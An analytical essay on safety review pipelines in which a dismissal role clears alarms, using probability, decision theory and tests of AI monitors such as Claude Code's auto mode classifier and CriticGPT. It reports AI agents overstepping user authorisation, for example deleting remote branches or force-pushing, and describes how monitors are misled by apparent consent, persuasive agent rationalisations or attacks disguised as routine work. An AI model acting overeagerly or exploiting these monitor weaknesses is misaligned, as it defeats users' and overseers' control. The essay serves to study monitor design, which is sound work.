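# Safety review pipelines that include a role arguing against raising alarms

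## What a dismissal role is and why systems have one

A safety review pipeline is a chain of people and software that searches a stream of items, such as messages, prescriptions, login records or pieces of code, for the few that could do harm. In many pipelines, a person, an AI model or a committee has a *dismissal role*. Whoever holds this role argues that alarms raised by the rest of the chain are unfounded, or clears those that are. The role might make a pipeline miss real dangers, or it might help by sparing reviewers many false alarms.

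Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs commands on the user's behalf, to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code project). The assistant listed the branches on the remote server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Suppose a detector registers the bulk deletion and raises an alarm. A second model, in the dismissal role, then argues for allowing the command on the grounds that the user asked for a clean-up, the branches are old, and cleaning up means deleting old branches. A *judge*, the person or model that makes the final decision, weighs the alarm against this defence.

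The defence is plausible, but the judge should reject it because, as Anthropic points out, the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. But if the user had named those branches and that server, the same command would have triggered a false alarm, and the defence would have been correct.

### Counting the errors

An *alarm* is a signal from a person or system that an item may be dangerous. Suppose a pipeline monitors 1,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. The *base rate*, the share of monitored items that are dangerous, is 1%. A detector raises 60 alarms, 9 of them about dangerous actions. The other 51 are *false positives*, alarms about something harmless. The detector misses the tenth dangerous action, which is a *false negative*, a real danger that the pipeline lets through. A danger that the detector flags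 but a later stage dismisses is also a false negative. The detector's *sensitivity*, the share of real dangers it catches, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are about real dangers, is 9 out of 60, or 15%.

Two common ways of counting false positives are easy to confuse. Anthropic's engineers use the false-positive rate, the fraction of harmless actions that the system blocks. For the detector above, this is about 5% (51 out of 990). But what matters to whoever has to read the alarms is the fraction of them that are false, which is 85% for the same detector.

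If a dismissal role then reads the 60 alarms and clears 46 of them, 45 harmless and one dangerous, 14 alarms remain, 8 of them real. Precision rises from 15% to 57%, and the sensitivity of the whole pipeline falls from 90% to 80%. *True-alarm retention*, the share of correct alarms that survive the dismissal role, is 8 out of 9, or 89%. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, reports another measure, how often a dismissed alarm was benign. Here that is 45 out of 46, or 98%. A dismissal role can score this high and still lose one real alarm in nine, because most of the alarms it reads are harmless.

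### Where the false alarms come from

A detector that raises many alarms about harmless activity is often doing what its designers wanted. Tsegai and colleagues describe detection rules that security teams tune for broad coverage, so the rules fire repeatedly on common patterns. Many of the resulting alarms are what they call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that particular organisation. Only a check of the local context can establish this. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives a similar reason for putting human reviewers behind its automated detection of violent content, since automated systems may pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance.

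*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how online platforms detect abuse, describes a detection stage that favours throughput and recall (sensitivity), followed by a review stage that shifts towards precision and fairness. A dismissal role is one way to make that shift.

### The forms the role takes

The simplest form is a second-stage filter. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast classifier instructed to "err on the side of blocking" gives a yes-or-no answer on each action that the standing rules have not already allowed. If it flags an action, a second stage examines the same material, reasoning step by step, to reduce false positives. If the second stage clears the action, the action runs and the user sees no prompt. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a comparable step in Anthropic's code review product. Several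 agents search a proposed change for bugs, and the system then checks the suspected bugs to filter out false positives before posting comments. A person still decides whether to approve the change.

Other designs are modelled on a courtroom. *Aetheria* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a content-safety system built from several AI agents, in which a "Strict Debater" argues against a "Loose Debater". The Loose Debater plays a naive user or a defence attorney and looks for an innocent context, such as education, art or news reporting. Its instructions allow it to raise its risk score only when compelling new evidence of harm appears that no safe context can explain. After two rounds, an "Arbiter" gives the verdict. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic, a defender and a judge to decide whether a chatbot's answer was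 unsafe. The defender offers alternative readings, qualifications and counter-evidence, and the judge reviews the full exchange.

On large platforms, the role is more often a second opinion before enforcement. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. They may find a violation, send the case on for closer review, or dismiss or deprioritise it as low risk. In a related form of the role, a manager or team decides whether an alarm should go further up or outside the organisation. OpenAI investigates cases more deeply when they show signs of serious real-world harm, and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It can therefore accept an alarm as grounds for banning a user but dismiss it as grounds for calling the police.

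Finally, some systems let the user *override* an alarm, or go ahead despite it. A doctor who sees an allergy warning and prescribes the drug anyway has dismissed the alarm, though nobody appointed the doctor to argue against warnings. In this form, the person whose plan set off the alarm also judges it. The doctor knows the patient, but also wants to get on with the work.

### Two questions that sort them

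Dismissal roles differ most in what happens to an alarm after someone rejects it. A *binding dismissal* removes the alarm, so no later reviewer sees it. An *advisory dismissal* is an argument sent to a judge, who still sees the alarm and decides. The roles also differ in their instructions, and some instructions require arguing for dismissal whatever the facts, while others require checking the alarm and reporting the findings.

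| Form | Example | Effect of a dismissal | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-stage filter | Anthropic's auto mode | Binding | Check |
| Second-stage filter | Anthropic's code review | Binding for the suspected bug; a person still approves the code | Check |
| Defender in a debate | He and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | Advisory | Dismiss |
| Second opinion before enforcement | OpenAI's reviewers | Apparently binding | Check |
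| Decision to escalate | OpenAI's referrals to police | Binding as far as the police are concerned | Check |
| User override | Doctor and drug warning | Binding | None; the user has a plan to carry out |

No system in the table both orders a role to dismiss alarms and gives it the power to remove them, which would on its face be the riskiest combination. But a checker that receives only flagged items is closer to this combination than it looks, because whatever its instructions, it can keep or remove an alarm but cannot add one that the detector missed.

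An advisory dismissal can also be binding in practice. A deprioritised alarm stays in the queue, but if nobody ever reaches the bottom of the queue, the effect is the same as removing it. A judge's rules can favour one side, too. Aetheria's Arbiter first checks whether the Loose Debater has shown a benign context, considers evidence of a violation only if it has not, and treats ambiguous content as safe. Tsegai and colleagues' system favours escalation. One agent proposes dismissing or escalating an alarm, a second challenges the proposal, and the judge requires stronger evidence to close the alarm than to pass it on. Both designs are advisory, but a weak argument for dismissal could succeed in the first and fail in the second.

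### How this differs from the usual devil's advocate

A dismissal role, which argues against raising alarms, differs from a devil's advocate, so the familiar case for devil's advocates does not necessarily apply to it. The original devil's advocate was a Catholic official who assembled every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood, in an office dating from the late sixteenth century. A modern devil's advocate attacks whatever view a group already favours, and in security matters that view is often a comforting one.

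Marchio (2023) gives an example in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. On October 4, 1973, two days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint report that major hostilities remained unlikely. After the war, the director of central intelligence, William Colby, called for an "automatic challenge" to the consensus, and his staff spent about a year drafting proposals for one. The mechanism was plainly intended to challenge the next reassuring consensus, but the agencies never formally adopted it.

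In 1973, a dismissal role would have argued against the warnings of war. It would have drawn on reports like the one the CIA circulated on October 3, in which a Syrian officer explained that his country was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. An argument for dismissal typically offers an innocent explanation like this for a worrying fact. An advocate who wrongly attacks a reassuring view makes the group spend time on a danger that does not exist, whereas one who wrongly attacks a warning and wins leads people to stop looking at a real danger.

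One objection from Colby's time applies to both kinds of advocate. Some officials his staff interviewed thought the device artificial, because everyone knows the advocate is playing a part, and the part pushes its holder towards increasingly extreme positions. In a dismissal role, this could lead a judge to discount a defence that would have been made regardless of the facts, or to give weight to an ingenious argument that nobody, including its author, believes.

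### Two hypotheses

According to the first hypothesis, a dismissal role makes a pipeline repeatedly miss the same kinds of danger. Almost any alarm has an innocent reading, and that reading fits best when the danger resembles ordinary activity. Anthropic makes this point about overeager AI agents, where there is no hostile reasoning to detect because the action looks like sensible problem-solving that has gone past what the user authorised. Its engineers also remove the agent's own messages from what the classifier reads, since an agent could use persuasive rationalisations to talk the classifier into a bad decision. A dismissal role instructed to find the innocent reading reintroduces that kind of text. Wrong dismissals are also hard to notice. Reviewers complain about false alarms, but as Tsegai and colleagues observe, a wrongly closed alarm may get no further review, and the attack goes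 on undetected. Adjusting the system in response to complaints therefore tends to make it dismiss more alarms.

The rival hypothesis is that a filter could help the pipeline catch more real alarms overall, even if it loses a few, because exhausted reviewers may miss the real alarms they receive. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in people's response after many alarms, most of them false or unimportant. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians who become desensitised and ignore critical warnings along with meaningless ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors overlook true ones. Anthropic built auto mode because users who had to approve every command stopped paying close attention to what they approved, and some could be expected to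 switch the prompts off altogether.

Both hypotheses rest on assumptions that could be wrong. The first assumes that somebody would have acted on the lost alarms. The second assumes that reviewers use the attention they save on the remaining alarms, but they might relax instead, or their employer might give them more work. The second also fits binding dismissals much better than advisory ones, because an advisory dismissal leaves the judge to read both the alarm and an argument against it, which may take longer than reading the alarm alone.

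### What evidence would separate them

True-alarm retention tests the first hypothesis most directly. If a role clears many false alarms and nearly all the true ones survive, it can do little harm. Low retention would strongly support the hypothesis, especially if the lost alarms share a feature that an attacker could copy.

Low retention alone does not settle the matter, because the second hypothesis concerns what people do with the remaining alarms. Testing it requires comparing reviewers with and without the filter on the same items. In the earlier example, a tired reviewer might notice only 6 of the 9 real dangers among 60 alarms, but all 8 of those among the 14 alarms the filter leaves. The pipeline would then catch two more dangers, even though the filter had wrongly cleared one. A fresh, careful reviewer who would have noticed all 9 would miss the one the filter cleared. For an advisory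 role, the equivalent test is to give the same alarms to the same kind of judge with and without the defender's argument, and count how many correct alarms the judge upholds each time.

Whether a system seems to be an improvement can depend on what it is compared with. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all permission prompts, and arguably a step backwards for those who had been carefully checking every action. Workload figures cannot replace either comparison. Tsegai and colleagues note that a system that dismissed every alarm would send analysts no work while missing every attack. An evaluator therefore has to know the true status of both the dismissed and the surviving items, but in a working pipeline nobody goes back to read the dismissed ones.

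## What probability and decision theory predict

Part of the disagreement between the two hypotheses is a matter of arithmetic. The error rates of the detector and the dismissal role, together with the base rate of danger, determine how many dangers a pipeline catches and how bad a missed danger must be before the role does more harm than good. Some of these inputs are hard to measure, but the arithmetic shows which ones matter most.

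### Stages in series

For a pipeline with binding dismissal to catch a dangerous item, the detector has to flag it and the dismissal role has to keep the alarm. The probability of both events is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

end-to-end sensitivity = detector's sensitivity × true-alarm retention

The pipeline's sensitivity is the detector's sensitivity multiplied by retention, the share of true alarms the role keeps. Retention cannot exceed 1, so the role lowers sensitivity unless it keeps every true alarm. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the medical version, in which a patient counts as ill only if two tests are both positive. Statisticians call this rule "believe the negative", and it can never be more sensitive than either test alone. Losses compound, so four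 clearing stages that each keep 95% of the true alarms they receive keep 81% overall.

Suppose a pipeline monitors 10,000 items, of which 50 are dangerous. The detector catches 95% of the dangerous items and flags 8% of the harmless ones. The dismissal role then keeps 85% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. (The fractions are averages over many such batches.)

| | Dangerous items | Harmless items | Share dangerous | End-to-end sensitivity |
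|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% | |
| Flagged by the detector | 47.5 | 796 | 5.6% | 95% |
| Kept by the dismissal role | 40.4 | 39.8 | 50% | 81% |

Precision jumps because a true alarm is 17 times as likely to survive as a false one (retention rates of 85% and 5%). Survival therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 17, from about 1:17 to about 1:1.

Of the 763 dismissed alarms, 7.1 are real. Although more than 99% of the dismissals are correct, a dismissed alarm is almost twice as likely to be dangerous as an item picked at random, and 34 times as likely as an item the detector never flagged. An auditor looking for missed dangers would therefore find them faster among the dismissed alarms than anywhere else outside the queue.

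### Adding a human reviewer

The series rule leaves out the attention that a shorter queue may save, on which the second hypothesis rests. Without the role, a human reviewer faces 843 alarms and notices some share of the real ones. With it, the reviewer faces 80 and perhaps notices a larger share. The role raises the number of dangers caught only if

retention × catch rate on the short queue > catch rate on the long queue

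If retention is 0.85 and the reviewer catches 90% of the real alarms in the short queue, the left side is 76.5%. A reviewer whose catch rate fell to 60% in the long queue would find 28.5 dangers without the role and 36.3 with it. A reviewer who still caught 85% in the long queue would find 40.4 without the role and about four fewer with it. The role helps only if the long queue lowers the reviewer's catch rate by a larger proportion than the role lowers the number of real alarms, here 15%. Experiments would have to test whether fatigue has that large an effect.

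Many evaluations leave this effect out. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) examine AI systems that remove mammograms from a radiologist's queue when they look free of cancer. Such a device resembles binding dismissal, except that it screens every scan and not only flagged ones. Researchers usually test these devices by applying the AI to old scans and assuming that radiologists would have read the remaining scans as they did before. Under that assumption, sensitivity can only stay the same or fall. Fan and colleagues expect real radiologists to change their thresholds when a larger share of the scans they read show cancer, so such a simulation cannot rule out a benefit from the shorter queue.

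A limit on the reviewer's time can matter more than fatigue. Suppose the reviewer can read only 300 alarms, takes them in random order, and catches 90% of the real ones among them. Without the role, the reviewer would find about 15 dangers, compared with 36 when the role deletes the alarms it dismisses. Here it would be better for the role to move dismissed alarms to the back of the queue. The reviewer would then read the 80 surviving alarms and 220 of the dismissed ones, and would find about 38 dangers if their attention held up.

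A stricter detector would also shorten the queue. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic alarm and the person watching it as a single detection system whose two parts receive noisy, partly overlapping information. They found that the usual practice of setting the threshold to suit the alarm alone does not give the best combined performance, and that designers could gain a great deal by taking the person's workload into account. A dismissal role therefore has to do better than a well-chosen detector threshold. It has a good chance if it can consult information the detector lacks, such as whether an administrator had scheduled the suspicious activity, but the case for it is much weaker if it only rereads the same signals.

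### Putting a price on the errors

Counting dangers caught treats reviewers' time as free. To include it, let C_FP be the cost of pursuing an alarm about something harmless, and C_FN the cost of letting a danger through, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If an alarm has probability p of being real, pursuing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and dismissing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The two are equal at

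p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and an alarm deserves pursuit whenever p is above p*. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this threshold and notes that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a missed danger costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, p* is about 1%, and the detector's queue, at 5.6%, is well worth reading even though 17 of every 18 alarms are false.

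With a perfect reviewer, who catches every real alarm in either queue, the role avoids 756 false alarms but adds 7.1 missed dangers. It is therefore worth having only if a missed danger is less than 756/7.1, or about 106, times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold p* gives the same answer, because 0.93% of the dismissed alarms are real and p* equals 0.93% at that ratio.

The role is easier to justify when a long queue tires the reviewer, because the reviewer would have missed some of the real alarms that the role removes. If the reviewer catches 85% of real alarms in the long queue and 90% in the short one, the break-even ratio rises to about 187. If the catch rate in the long queue falls below 76.5%, the role reduces work and also lets fewer dangers through, so it is justified at any cost ratio.

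The break-even ratio also depends heavily on the base rate. It equals the odds that an item is harmless, multiplied by the share of harmless items that the detector flags and the role clears (7.6%), and divided by the corresponding share of dangerous items (14.25%). With the error rates held fixed and a perfect reviewer:

| Base rate | Precision before the role | Precision after | False alarms cleared per true alarm lost |
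|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.6% | 9% | 1,066 |
| 0.5% | 5.6% | 50% | 106 |
| 5% | 38% | 91% | 10 |

For a given cost ratio, a dismissal role is easier to defend when danger is rare, but rare dangers are often the most harmful, which makes the role harder to defend. The table also shows that if an attack raises the base rate tenfold, a role tuned before the attack keeps clearing alarms at the old rate, even though each wrong dismissal now comes with a tenth as many correct ones. Elkan proves a formula for updating probabilities when the base rate changes, but it assumes that dangerous and harmless items each look the same as before. An attacker trying to look harmless would violate that assumption.

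Real estimates of how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm are hard to find. For mammography, Fan and colleagues use an estimate that finding a cancer is worth 162 times as much as sparing a healthy woman an unnecessary recall. This figure is based on US radiologists' behaviour and assumes that experienced readers already strike the best balance. Their estimate for European screening, where two radiologists read each scan, is 111. The role in the worked example, at 106, would narrowly fail by the European figure and clearly fail by the US one.

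Fan and colleagues applied the test to a US study in which 0.7% of scans showed cancer. When the AI removed about a fifth of the scans, sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1%, and unnecessary recalls fell from 6.5% to 5.8% of healthy cases. It avoided roughly 200 recalls for each cancer missed, which is better than 162, but they could not distinguish the improvement from chance. When it removed half the scans, sensitivity was 82.7%, and it avoided only about 45 recalls for each cancer missed. These calculations leave out the time radiologists save, which is the main reason for using the device, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss might be worth the reduction in reading.

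In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder find that the number of positive tests to require before treating a patient also depends on how the benefit of treating a sick patient compares with the harm of treating a healthy one. In their bowel cancer example, for a patient with a 2% chance of the disease, a single stool test is best if the benefit is more than 20 times the harm. If it is between about 2 and 20 times the harm, requiring a second positive test is better, although this lowers sensitivity from 73% to 68%. A confirming stage is therefore a good idea when false alarms do serious harm, but not when misses are much worse.

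### When errors go together

The series rule is exact if retention is measured on the true alarms that this detector raises. A developer may instead test the dismissal role on a separate set of dangerous items and multiply the result by the detector's sensitivity, which assumes that the two make mistakes independently. Böttcher and Felder make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers usually report the accuracy of one test at a time, but they concede that real results may be correlated.

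The 76.5% figure also assumes independent errors if its two inputs come from separate tests. Suppose there are 100 true alarms, of which the role wrongly clears 15 and a fresh reviewer, shown all 100, would miss 10. If the errors are independent, the two together catch 76.5. If all 10 that the reviewer would miss are among the 15 that the role clears, they catch 85, and if none are, they catch 75. The break-even point therefore varies by ten percentage points, even though the role and the reviewer are each equally accurate in all three cases.

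Fanshawe and colleagues report data from 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 8.5% tested positive the second time. If the tests were independent, about 11 of the 129 false positives would be expected to test positive again, but 63 did. Whatever caused a false positive on the first test often caused one on the second. Among the ten patients with cancer, the dependence helped. The first test detected nine, and the second detected eight of those nine but not the tenth patient, so both tests detected 80% of the cancers, compared with the 72% expected under independence. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is what theory predicts for similar tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states that, with positive dependence, the second test is more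 sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative.

A dismissal role that resembles its detector may therefore lose fewer true alarms than its own test scores suggest, while also clearing fewer false ones. The opposite case is more dangerous. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test for the coronavirus and a test for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the PCR test is likely to be negative, so a rule requiring both to be positive could miss most infected people. A pipeline would have the same flaw if its detector caught attacks while they were being prepared and its dismissal role cleared any alarm when no damage was visible.

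Averages can hide another kind of clustering. Suppose nine in ten true alarms concern blatant behavior, and the rest concern behavior disguised as routine work. If the role keeps 94% of the first group and 4% of the second, it still keeps 85% overall. But if an attacker learned to produce only the disguised kind, the role would keep only 4% of the true alarms, which is the repeated failure that the first hypothesis predicts.

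Having several models vote on each dismissal helps less the more their errors overlap. If three models each wrongly clear 15% of true alarms, independently of one another, a majority wrongly clears only 6%. If they all err on the same alarms, the majority still wrongly clears 15%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the second case is closer to the truth. On its multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model and several Anthropic models all got the same 6 of 46 hard science questions wrong. Using better models may not solve the problem either, since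 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree with each other more when they are wrong. All of this evidence comes from tasks other than judging alarms, so it is a reason to measure the overlap in a pipeline but does not show how large it is.

### Giving the argument to a judge

The effect of an advisory dismissal depends on how the judge uses the argument. An ideal judge starts with a probability that the alarm is real, updates it correctly by Bayes' rule after hearing the defence, and picks the action with the lower expected loss. Ignoring the defence would leave the expected loss unchanged, and the judge departs from the original decision only when the updated probability gives the other action a lower expected loss. Averaged over all the arguments the judge might hear, the expected loss can therefore fall or stay the same, but not rise.

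The worked example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the role recommends verdicts to an ideal judge, and a perfect reviewer checks every alarm the judge upholds. The losses below are per batch, where one unit is the loss from one false alarm.

| Cost of a missed danger | No dismissal role | Binding dismissal | Advice to an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 796 | 396 | 396 |
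| 200 false alarms | 796 | 1,465 | 796 |

If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for upholding an alarm, p*, is about 2%. An alarm that the role wants to dismiss has a 0.93% chance of being real, so the judge closes it. If missing a danger is 200 times as bad, p* is 0.5%, and the judge upholds the same alarm despite the role's advice. In that case, making the role's dismissals binding would nearly double the expected loss, while advice adds no loss because the judge can reject it.

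The guarantee holds only on average, so a good argument can still mislead an ideal judge about a particular alarm. It also assumes that listening takes no time or effort, which is false for a person with 843 alarms to read. Most importantly, it holds only if the judge knows how often a defence this convincing appears for dangerous items and how often for harmless ones. If the role must always argue for dismissal, the existence of a defence is not evidence, and only its content can count.

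A persuadable judge gives defences more weight than they deserve. Suppose a defender writes equally plausible defences for real and false alarms. An ideal judge would learn nothing from them and leave the probability that an alarm is real at 5.6%. A judge who takes each defence to be ten times as likely when the item is harmless would lower it to 0.6%. If missing a danger is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold p* is about 1%, so this judge would close every alarm and lose all 47.5 real ones. A binding role that retained 85% of real alarms would have lost about seven. In practice alarms differ in strength, and a persuadable judge would probably lose the weaker ones first. Even so, leaving the final decision to a judge makes an advisory role safe only if the judge can tell whether a well-written defence is sound.

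### Paying opposed advocates

The argument so far assumes that the evidence has already been gathered. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will make the effort to gather it. Their economic model gives the best-known theoretical reason to employ someone who argues for one side.

In a simple version, a decision-maker can favour cause A, favour cause B, or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for each cause. Searching for evidence for one cause costs an investigator K and succeeds with probability x, independently of the search for the other. The decision-maker favours a cause if the evidence found supports only that cause, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The decision-maker cannot observe effort and can base pay only on the final decision, not on the evidence produced.

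A neutral investigator in this position has little incentive to search for evidence on both sides. Suppose each search independently succeeds with probability x and costs K, and the investigator is paid w if either cause wins and nothing if the status quo stands. Searching one side earns xw − K on average. Searching both earns 2x(1 − x)w − 2K, because the findings cancel out if both searches succeed, so the investigator is paid only when exactly one does. The second search is worthwhile only if x(1 − 2x)w is at least K, which no payment can achieve when x is one half or more.

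Two opposed advocates avoid this problem. Each searches for evidence on one side and receives w only if that side wins, which happens with probability x(1 − x) when both search. The smallest payment that makes each advocate search is K/[x(1 − x)], so the expected total payment is 2K. With x = 0.4, a neutral investigator would have to be paid an expected 6K to do the same two searches, three times as much.

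This model seems to describe an alarm queue well. An analyst who has found signs of an attack gains little by also finding the maintenance ticket that explains them. The detector has in effect already searched for evidence of an attack, and a dismissal role adds the missing search for innocent explanations. But several of the model's assumptions fit alarms badly.

The advantage of advocates in this model depends on paying investigators according to the decision rather than the evidence they find. If the decision-maker could pay K/x for each piece of evidence, one neutral investigator would search both sides at no extra cost. An organisation running AI models can often do something similar by instructing one model to look for evidence on both sides and checking its records to confirm that it did. The assumption that rewards depend on decisions fits better where managers judge staff by how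 many alarms they close, or where developers train a model by rewarding it whenever the judge takes its side. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the model to contracts that pay for information as well as decisions and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents, so the advantage of advocates may survive this objection.

A more serious difficulty is that an advocate in the model either finds evidence or does not, whereas a dismissal role can easily offer an innocent explanation that nobody has checked. The model's payments encourage advocates to search for evidence because that is the only way to win, but they would also encourage storytelling if a good story could win. The model also assumes that the decision-maker draws the right conclusion from whatever the advocates present, so it cannot show that advocacy is safe when the decision-maker can be misled.

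Advocates also have an incentive to hide evidence that helps the other side. In the model, this can preserve the status quo too often, because one advocate may hide a damaging fact when the other has found nothing. In an alarm queue, every alarm is either pursued or closed, so there is no neutral status quo and a tie must count as one or the other. If ties close the alarm, the advocate arguing against it may cause a missed attack by hiding a sign of danger.

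The model supports using a pair of advocates, but many pipelines have only a defender. Their detector stops after raising an alarm, so it cannot look for further evidence when the defender offers an excuse. Lin and colleagues' debate system, which has both a critic and a defender, is closer to the model's design than a single second-stage filter is. The advocates in the model also never make the decision, so the model does not support making a defender's dismissal of an alarm binding.

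## Tests of AI filters that clear alarms

In many pipelines, an AI model's decision to dismiss an alarm is final, and no judge hears the case for keeping the alarm. Almost every test of such a filter reports how many false alarms it clears, but some don't report how many true alarms it wrongly clears.

### Critics that found more and invented more

Early work on AI critics aimed to raise more alarms. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to read code written by ChatGPT and comment on its errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and then rated critiques of it. OpenAI used the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique, and then trained the critic to score well on it. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the experienced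 contractors OpenAI paid to review the same code. It also invented bugs, and longer critiques were more likely to include invented or trivial ones.

A search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search turned this trade-off into a setting. For each piece of code, the procedure forced the model to quote passages and comment on them, drew 28 samples, and kept the critique with the highest value of

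reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

The reward score tends to fall when a critique contains invented bugs, because the contractors had instructions to mark such critiques down. The second term adds a fixed amount, the modifier, for each comment. Suppose one critique has two solid comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five comments, one of them doubtful, and a score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the short critique totals 1.2 and the long one 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the short one totals 1.6 and the long one 1.9. OpenAI could therefore change the modifier to favor finding more bugs or inventing fewer, without retraining the model.

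Some contractors wrote their critiques starting from CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted a few comments and less often added any, so their role was in effect to dismiss some of CriticGPT's alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that these teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. But the contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code, which nobody with a long queue could do.

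OpenAI's next code reviewer moved the balance the other way. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use, and its successor deliberately gives up some sensitivity for precision because developers bypass a noisy reviewer. They want it to report a suspected bug only if

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of human checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

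This is the threshold p* from the previous section, with the reader's checking time as a separate term. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which roughly indicates its precision but not how many real bugs it withheld. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

Other developers have put a separate filter after the reviewer. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a model, tested on projects at the software company Atlassian, that screens AI-written review comments for claims with no basis in the code. It reached an F1 score of 0.85, and its verdicts agreed with developers' preferences 67% of the time. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, so readers cannot tell from it how many sound comments such a filter would remove. Some filter does seem to be needed, because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026)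 reports that language models tend to over-criticise correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

### The two-stage monitor in Claude Code

Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode with the first stage alone and with both stages. The second stage can clear what the first has flagged, so comparing the rates shows how many more real problems are missed when it is added.

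Its engineers used three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, in which the assistant had gone beyond what the user authorised. Each had been refused by an employee or flagged later. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside the organisation, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
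|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms. It kept about 89% of the correct alarms for overeager actions and 96% of those for data leaks.

In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push (a command that overwrites a project's shared history), but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It did not check whether the apparent consent covered everything the action would affect. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, without mentioning a force-push. Or the user might have approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission.

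These misses fit the first hypothesis. An overeager action grows out of a real request, so the user has nearly always said something that seems to allow it. Users rarely say anything that seems to allow sending passwords to an unknown server, which may be why the second stage wrongly cleared fewer of the synthetic leaks. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. They also tried hiding the user's messages and showing the classifier only the assistant's commands. Without those messages to mislead it, the classifier missed the fewest dangers, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

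These rates give the break-even ratio from the previous section, the number of false alarms that the second stage clears for each real one it loses. Of 10,000 actions, if 1 in 100 is dangerous, the second stage clears about 802 false alarms and loses 10.4 real ones, a ratio of about 77. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage clears about 809 false alarms and loses about one real one, a ratio of about 778. With the error rates for synthetic leaks, the two ratios are about 206 and 2,075.

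All the figures for overeager actions come from a sample of only 52. The rise from 6.6% to 17% is a difference of five or six actions. (The 6.6% may be an average over repeated runs, since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number.) If the second stage wrongly cleared 5 of the 52, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 4% to 21%, and the ratio at a base rate of 1 in 100 could be from about 40 to 190. The engineers also tuned the first stage on the same actions, so its 6.6% is probably too low. The sample also includes only dangers that somebody noticed.

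Even a ratio of 778 looks hard to defend if each false alarm is considered alone. When the monitor blocks a harmless action, the assistant receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to just one retry. Wiping out a team's work could easily be thousands of times worse. But false alarms accumulate, and their number matters because auto mode stops and asks the user after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. With the first stage alone, a long session would reach 20 false refusals after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Frequent stops would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

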